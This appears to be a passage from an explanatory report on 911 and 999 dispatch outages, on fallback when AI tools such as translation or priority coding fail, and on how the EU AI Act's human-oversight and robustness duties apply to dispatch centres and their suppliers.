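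Russell and Kirkwood (2026) reported in *Oakland police computer-aided dispatch back online but phone service still down* that CAD and the internet were working again by Thursday evening, about a day after the failure, but phone service was still affected. Barmann (2026), in *Friday Morning Constitutional*, still described the 911 system as disabled on Friday morning. It is unconfirmed when the phones fully recovered, how many callers failed to get through in the first 75 minutes, and whether any of them came to harm.

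### From noticing a failure to switching

Oakland's failure was obvious, as Bainbridge would have wanted, but rerouting calls took longer than BT had taken to decide to switch systems. Staff may have spent the time finding out whether the software or the lines were at fault, or waiting for a phone company to redirect the calls. The city had been faster in July 2023, when a power cut hit the same centre. KTVU's *Oakland 911 dispatch services fully restored, but failures previously predicted* reported the city's statement at the time that calls went to the sheriff after ten minutes without power.

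A centre can save time by deciding beforehand when to reroute calls and who may order it, or by making the switch automatic so that no supervisor has to diagnose the fault first. During an AT&T network outage, the City of Palo Alto told residents in *Phone Service into Police Communications Center Interrupted* to keep dialling 911 because their calls would switch automatically to Santa Clara County's centre.

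A fault is harder to detect when the only sign is that the phones have stopped ringing. If calls arrive at random at an average of 60 an hour, five minutes without one will occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so a supervisor should suspect a fault. At ten calls an hour, a five-minute gap will occur by chance about 43% of the time. A centre that relies only on silence will therefore be slowest to notice a fault at night, when calls are fewer. An automatic test call every few minutes would work equally well at any hour.

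### Records and staff

A frozen CAD screen may still show which officers are at which incidents, but that information immediately starts going out of date. Dispatchers who move to another building may not even have the frozen screen. It is unconfirmed how Oakland's dispatchers recovered their list of open incidents. Asking 30 crews by radio, at 15 seconds each, would occupy the channel for seven and a half minutes. Printing the list every few minutes, or saving it to a separate laptop, would shorten the radio check because dispatchers would only have to ask what had changed.

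BT's standby system lacked the caller's location, so control room staff had to ask for it. Paso Robles Daily News' *County 911 service restored after outage* reports a similar problem on a smaller scale in San Luis Obispo County, California, in August 2025, when 911 calls reached dispatchers without the caller's number or location. Asking works for most callers, but not for someone who is lost, can't speak or loses the connection before answering.

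Rerouting calls to a neighbouring centre does not reduce the number of people needed to answer them. In 2026, Oakland sensibly sent its own dispatchers, who knew the city, along with the calls. But a 2023 grand jury report, covered by ABC7 News, had already found that the centre had too few staff to answer every 911 call and was not ready for a major disaster. *America's 911 System Is Facing Its Own Emergency* (Duncan, 2026) describes an Oakland woman with a severe haemorrhage who called repeatedly on two phones that July while nobody answered.

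Responding only to Priority One calls reduces the work further but delays the response to other calls. A burglary report that can wait an hour may not be able to wait a day, and dispatchers still have to handle the postponed calls once the system is restored.

### How often centres rehearse

Little is confirmed about how often control rooms practise working without their systems. DSIT found strong evidence that BT and the emergency services regularly tested their plans, though often with only BT or a single control room taking part. It did not say how frequently they ran these tests.

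Ofcom's finding was harsher than DSIT's. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into BT following 999 emergency call service outage* (2023), lists BT's failure to have clearly defined and tested procedures for identifying, assessing and dealing with such an event. On BT's conduct, Ofcom's finding deserves more weight because Ofcom was investigating a possible breach of the law and BT admitted liability, while DSIT's review relied on evidence from the organisations involved and did not try to find fault.

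The two findings are easier to reconcile if testing equipment is treated as separate from training staff to use it. BT tested its software continuously, and the standby worked once calls reached it, so a test that only started the standby would have passed. The weak point was the transfer, which the staff on duty had to carry out early on a Sunday morning from poor instructions. In London in 1992, even the standby was untested.

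Practice also changes when a switch is worth the risk. In the earlier example, the switch had a one in four chance of going wrong. If drills reduced this to one in twenty, the expected harm from switching would fall from the equivalent of a 20-minute outage to that of a four-minute outage. Switching would then be worthwhile even if only one call in 40 were failing.

If a centre has four shift teams and drills one of them every three months, each team practises only once a year, and a call-taker who joins just after their team's drill may work for almost a year without one. A drill in one control room also doesn't test whether the neighbouring centre can take its calls. DSIT recommended a national exercise involving BT, the emergency services and government departments, to be held after April 2024. Whether it took place is unconfirmed.

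Maintenance can matter as much as practice. KTVU's *Technical issues impact 911 calls in Oakland, sources say backup systems failed* cites a source who said that the generator started during Oakland's 2023 power cut but that the switch connecting it to the centre did not work. The source also said that the city had known about the broken switch for months and had done no maintenance on the system in five years. If that is right, a drill that cut the mains power at a time the city chose would have exposed the problem.

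### Returning to normal

BT was much more careful about its return from the standby than about its first switch. At 11:54 it began putting non-emergency traffic on the two healthy server groups. It watched them for three hours before moving any emergency calls, and finished moving those two hours later. That evening, once it had applied a temporary fix to the faulty group, it again tried non-emergency traffic first. BT could wait because the standby was still working. In the morning it had put the faulty group straight back into service because nothing else was working.

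Oakland's return to its CAD system in 2023 went less well. City officials said the system was fully functional on Friday evening, but service failed again on Saturday morning, Local News Matters reported. A centre that sends its extra staff home and clears away the paper forms as soon as the screens come back will have to recall the staff and bring out the forms again if the system fails a second time.

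### Losing a translation tool at peak load

An AI tool that saves time can lead a centre to employ fewer people, who then cannot handle the calls without it. In a hypothetical centre that receives 60 calls in a normal busy hour, one in five callers needs translation. A call in English takes four minutes. A translated call takes five minutes with the AI tool and ten with a telephone interpreter. The average call therefore takes 4.2 minutes with the tool and 5.2 without it.

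The table gives the share of calls that the centre would answer within 15 seconds, calculated with the Erlang C formula, a common method for planning call centres. California's standard is 90%. During a storm, the centre receives 80 calls an hour.

| | Normal busy hour | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Nine call-takers, no tool | 92% | 67% |
| Eight call-takers, tool working | 94% | 77% |
| Eight call-takers, tool failed | 83% | 42% |

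After buying the tool, the centre can cut one post and still answer calls faster than before. Managers looking at ordinary weeks would see no harm in the cut. If the tool fails during a storm, the average wait rises from about half a minute to three minutes. If the centre had kept its ninth call-taker, the average wait would be just under a minute. English-speaking callers never needed the tool, but they wait just as long as the others because everyone is in the same queue.

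The formula assumes that nobody hangs up and that the load lasts long enough for the queue to settle, which could take a few hours in the last case. A 20-minute failure would do less damage. People who hang up and ring again would make the queue worse, as they did in London.

The centre could keep the ninth post, have someone on call, or arrange for a neighbouring centre to take some of its calls. But the neighbouring centre may be affected by the same storm or use the same tool. If the supplier's servers fail, every centre that uses them will call for interpreters at the same time.

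Oakland lost its phones and internet at the same time. A centre in that position would lose both an internet translation tool and the telephone interpreter meant to replace it, so it needs a way to reach interpreters that does not use the same lines, such as mobile phones on another network.

Losing transcription slows calls less but can remove information. Suppose a caller describes a man with a knife, and the call-taker relies on the transcript instead of typing notes. If the transcript disappears halfway through the call, CAD may still have the address but not the description. Call-takers can guard against this by entering the address and any danger to the crew by hand, but they will only do this under pressure if they do it on every call.

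Someone also needs the authority to declare the tool unusable. A call-taker can see that translation has stopped if the screen clearly shows it, but when the tool produces fluent mistranslations, the first hint may be that a caller's answers don't fit the questions. The call-taker should then be free to bring in an interpreter without asking anyone, and a supervisor who hears of two or three such calls should be able to turn the tool off for the whole room. Neither should first have to prove that the software is at fault, which took BT's specialists most of a morning.

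Restarting the translation tool requires the caution BT showed in the afternoon. A report from the supplier that the servers are running does not show that the translations are right. The centre could first test the tool on recorded calls with known translations, then use it on non-emergency lines, and keep interpreters on hand until the tool has worked throughout a busy period.

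## What the law requires of human oversight in dispatch

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, will require human oversight of many dispatch tools. As of December 2026, its oversight duties do not yet apply, because a recent amendment postponed them to December 2027. Public dispatch centres may be able to run older systems without meeting these duties until August 2030.

The Act divides responsibility between two parties. The provider, such as Corti, develops an AI system and puts it on the market. The deployer, usually the dispatch centre, uses the system under its own authority. The oversight duties fall on these organisations, not on individual call-takers or dispatchers.

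### Which dispatch tools are high-risk

The oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, and Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. Point 5(d) covers AI intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons", as quoted in *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA). The same point covers AI that dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, sets dispatch priorities, or triages emergency patients.

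The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of an assistant that transcribes a call, compares it with past calls and checks for signs of a life-threatening emergency. This closely resembles the software Copenhagen tried. Another example is a system that flags urgent callers in a queue, which is high-risk even though a call-taker decides whom to answer first.

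The classification depends on what the system is for, so a provider cannot avoid the duties by requiring a person to approve each result. In Europe, the nurse line prompts would still be high-risk despite Seattle's assurance that the dispatcher has the final say.

Some dispatch software may fall outside the Act because it doesn't count as AI. The Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. A standardized call system with a hand-written decision tree might not be subject to duties that would apply to a trained model producing the same codes. The boundary is unclear because the 2026 amendment lists expert systems, search and optimisation as AI techniques, and a program that proposes which ambulances to send may well use one of these.

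### Transcription, translation and the exceptions

According to the draft guidelines, a program that transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords is outside point 5(d), because it helps the call-taker evaluate the call but does not evaluate it. A police system that uses keywords to rank calls by urgency is high-risk. A program could therefore highlight "knife" in a transcript without falling under the rule, but would fall under it if it moved the call up the queue because of that word. Alerting a supervisor to the word, as in Hamilton County, is a borderline case.

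A system that does fall under point 5(d) may still qualify for an exception in Article 6(3). There are four grounds:

- The AI performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work a person has already completed.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and does not replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

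The provider decides whether its system qualifies for an exception, but must document its reasoning and register the system. The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly, and none applies to a system that profiles people. AI that makes a specific recommendation about a case does not count as preparatory work, so Seattle's prompts would not qualify on that ground.

The draft has no example of translating emergency calls. The closest example is in the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples. It exempts AI that translates applications for public benefits, because translation is an unavoidable step but does not decide who is eligible. The same reasoning could exempt live translation of emergency calls.

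However, a benefits office still has the original application and can ask for a second translation. The Commission also exempts software that summarises benefits interviews, but only if the case handler was present and can check the summary. A call-taker who doesn't speak the caller's language can't check a live translation in this way, which is a good argument against exempting it.

Combining tools can also remove an exemption. The Commission treats several AI components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision. Copenhagen's program passed its transcripts to a classifier, so the two would count together as one high-risk system. A centre that adds urgency scores to a plain transcription tool could bring the transcription under the high-risk rules too.

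New Orleans' AI would probably be high-risk under the Act if it were used in Europe, because it ends a call when the caller confirms a known crash. The Act's recitals do give detecting duplicates as an example of a narrow procedural task, but the Commission's example is a program that marks identical attachments in visa files without hiding any, and ending a call does much more than mark a duplicate.

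These interpretations come from draft guidelines and could change. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and said it would adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the vendor Secure Privacy. The final version's adoption is unconfirmed. The guidelines are not law, but regulators will probably use them as a starting point.

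### When the duties begin

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* set the current dates. It amended the Act in July 2026 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Date | What applies to dispatch |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Providers and deployers must support their staff's AI literacy; the 2026 amendment softened this duty |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for systems listed in Annex III, including point 5(d) |
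| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI covered by certain product laws, which may include some medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Suppose a provider first sells a priority program in 2026 and a city centre starts using it that year. The high-risk duties will not apply to it until August 2030 unless its design changes significantly after 2 December 2027. Another centre could buy an identical copy in 2029 and have the same deadline. For older systems not intended for public authorities, the duties apply only after a significant design change. It is unclear whether retraining a model counts as a significant design change, which matters for software that providers update often.

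The AI literacy duty already applies, but it is weak. Centres must take measures to develop their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Article 14 at a dispatch console

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five things the people overseeing a system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

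They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation. Copenhagen's call-takers needed to know how often an alert was false and which arrests the program tended to miss, not just its overall accuracy.

Under the Act, monitoring includes "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a cue that the system has degraded. A screen that looks the same whether the program is running or down would be hard to reconcile with this wording, though the Act does not prescribe a warning light or a time limit.

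The overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) warn in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that providers may think a notice in the manual satisfies this requirement. They argue that providers should have to check whether their measures work, because the Act requires effective oversight. Laboratory experiments support their concern, since instructions alone have not reliably prevented the bias. But Laux and Ruschemeier also warn against making operators so suspicious that they reject good advice.

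Operators must be able to interpret the output correctly. Copenhagen's alerts, which gave no reasons, would have made this difficult.

The people overseeing an AI system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. A system that let call-takers raise a call's priority but never lower it would probably not meet this requirement, though a provider could argue that the restriction was proportionate because sending too little help is usually more dangerous than sending too much.

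Finally, they must be able to intervene or stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state". Stopping an AI call-taker is safe only if its callers then reach a person. The provider can build a stop button, but the centre has to decide who may press it and have enough staff to take over the calls the system was handling.

### Robustness and the centre's own duties

Article 15 requires providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those in its surroundings, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, but Article 15 does not require every system to have a backup.

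A single accuracy figure could hide the kind of bias the Seattle memo warned about. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the provider's technical documentation must also cover accuracy for specific groups. Before buying a tool, a centre could ask for separate error rates for callers with strong accents or speech disabilities.

Article 26 requires the centre to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Authority here corresponds to formal authority, while competence, training and support are part of what makes control effective.

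Article 26 does not list time among the things that operators must have. "Support" could include enough staff to give them time to check a code, but the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A centre could therefore dispute how much time it must give its operators.

Article 26 also requires the centre to monitor the system and suspend its use if the centre has reason to believe the system presents a risk. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

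### A wrong priority code with seconds to decide

Suppose a centre starts using a new AI priority system in January 2028, when the duties apply. A faulty update cuts its accuracy from 95% to 80%, but the screen looks the same. Three days later, a man calls with chest pain and the system gives him a low priority. The call-taker is allowed to change the priority but has four seconds before the call moves on. She leaves it as it is, and the ambulance arrives far too late.

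The wrong code does not by itself prove a breach, because Article 15 does not require perfection. A system with a declared accuracy of 95% will still get about 50 codes wrong in every 1,000.

The lack of any warning that the system had degraded is a stronger ground for a case against the provider. Article 14 lists monitoring separately from overriding, so the override button does not make up for giving operators no way to notice a serious decline. The provider might reply that nobody can measure accuracy live, because the correct priority often becomes clear only when the crew arrives. But it could have tested the update on recorded calls, and the system could have tracked how often it gave each code. At a centre that takes 1,000 calls a day, an overnight drop from 12% to 7% in the share given top priority would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

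Who is responsible for the four-second limit depends on where it came from.

| What investigators find | Duty probably breached | By whom |
|---|---|---|
| The system gave no sign of the decline, although a practical check would have revealed it | Article 14, monitoring | Provider |
| The software locked the code after four seconds | Article 14, override | Provider |
| The centre set the limit, or had too few staff to allow more time | Article 26, support | Centre, though it could dispute what "support" requires |
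| The instructions required daily test calls and the centre did not make them | Article 26, following instructions | Centre |
| The provider reported the fault and the centre kept using the system | Article 26, suspending use | Centre |

On the facts given, the provider probably breached Article 14. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces Article 16(a), which makes the provider responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements. The centre may also have breached Article 26, but the call-taker breached neither article. If the same events happened in December 2026, none of these duties would apply yet.

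Proving that automation bias caused the mistake would be harder. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single decision is rarely enough to prove it, and expect courts to rely on experts who review the records. Suppose call-takers accepted 980 of 1,000 logged codes within three seconds. This suggests they seldom had time to check, but it does not show why the call-taker in this case accepted the code. She may have considered the symptoms and reached the same wrong conclusion herself.

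A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide turnover if that is higher. Each member state decides how far public authorities can be fined, so a public dispatch centre might break the rules without paying a fine.

### Liability for following or overruling AI

A fine does not compensate the patient's family, and whether they can recover damages depends mainly on other laws. A court considering negligence would usually ask whether the call-taker acted reasonably with the information she had. Accepting a code that looked normal, with four seconds to decide, is easier to defend than accepting one after the caller has said the patient is turning blue.

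The EU planned a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It could allow the family to claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence, though they would still have to show that a defect caused the harm.

An operator who overrules AI may feel more exposed to blame than one who follows it. If she overrules a correct code and the patient dies, the log will record that she rejected the right answer, whereas if she accepts a wrong code, she can blame the software. Neither choice automatically makes her liable, but fear of blame could discourage her from overruling a code even when she has good reason. Seattle's policy of not penalising dispatchers for ignoring prompts helps with this. A centre could go further by reviewing a sample of accepted codes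 as carefully as the ones operators changed.

### Binding rules and advice in the United States

No confirmed American equivalent of point 5(d) binds every 911 centre. The EU Act does not govern Seattle's use of Corti's software, even though Corti is a Danish company. It would apply if Corti sold the same system to a centre in Europe.

Federal rules on AI oversight mostly do not apply to local dispatch. A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025 requires human oversight of high-impact AI, but it is addressed to federal agencies, and cities and counties run most 911 centres. The risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary. CISA's overview of AI in emergency centres describes how it is used and does not require centres to keep an operator in control.

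States can bind local centres, but it is unconfirmed whether any state had a specific rule on overseeing AI in dispatch by December 2026. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and later postponed it. Its current status is also unconfirmed, as is whether it would cover a 911 priority code.

NENA and APCO can write standards for the profession, but these bind a centre only if a law, a contract or the centre's own rules adopt them. It is unconfirmed whether either has a standard specifically on human oversight of AI. APCO's plan to build its call protocols into an AI assistant is a product partnership and creates no legal duty.

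Contracts and local rules, such as Seattle's surveillance ordinance, may therefore matter most. A city could write something like Article 14 into its contract with a supplier, requiring the supplier to report degraded performance, provide a working override and pay compensation for failures. Patients' families can sue, but many states protect 911 centres and their staff from claims of ordinary negligence.

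### Do oversight rules shift blame to operators?

Critics argue that requiring human oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares vague claims about a "human in the loop" to greenwashing. It quotes the legal scholar Ben Green, who wrote in 2022 that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". A dispatch centre could install an unreliable priority system, give call-takers four seconds to correct it and blame them for the errors they miss.

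Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. That result undermines the assumption that adding a person always makes AI safer. It does not show that people did worse with AI than without it, because the comparison was with whichever was better.

The criticism applies well to rules that depend on whether a human took part. The EU's data protection law gives people certain rights only when a decision is based "solely on automated processing", so an organisation has an incentive to add a person who approves everything. The AI Act largely avoids this problem for dispatch. A system still falls under point 5(d) when a person approves its output, and the provider and the centre still have their own duties when that person makes a mistake.

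This is a good reply to the claim that the Act makes operators legally responsible for everything they could have overruled, but it is less convincing as a prediction of who will be blamed after a death. The call-taker's decision is recorded to the second, while poor design and understaffing take longer to investigate. Her employer can also discipline her long before a regulator reaches a conclusion about the provider.

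The Act also divides responsibility for automation bias awkwardly. It gives only the provider an explicit duty concerning the bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the deployer controls workload and training, which also affect it. They argue that Article 26 should be read as requiring deployers to address the bias too, and that future technical standards should refer to current research on it. For dispatch, such a standard could require providers and centres to test whether working call-takers, at realistic call volumes, notice wrong codes in time to change them.
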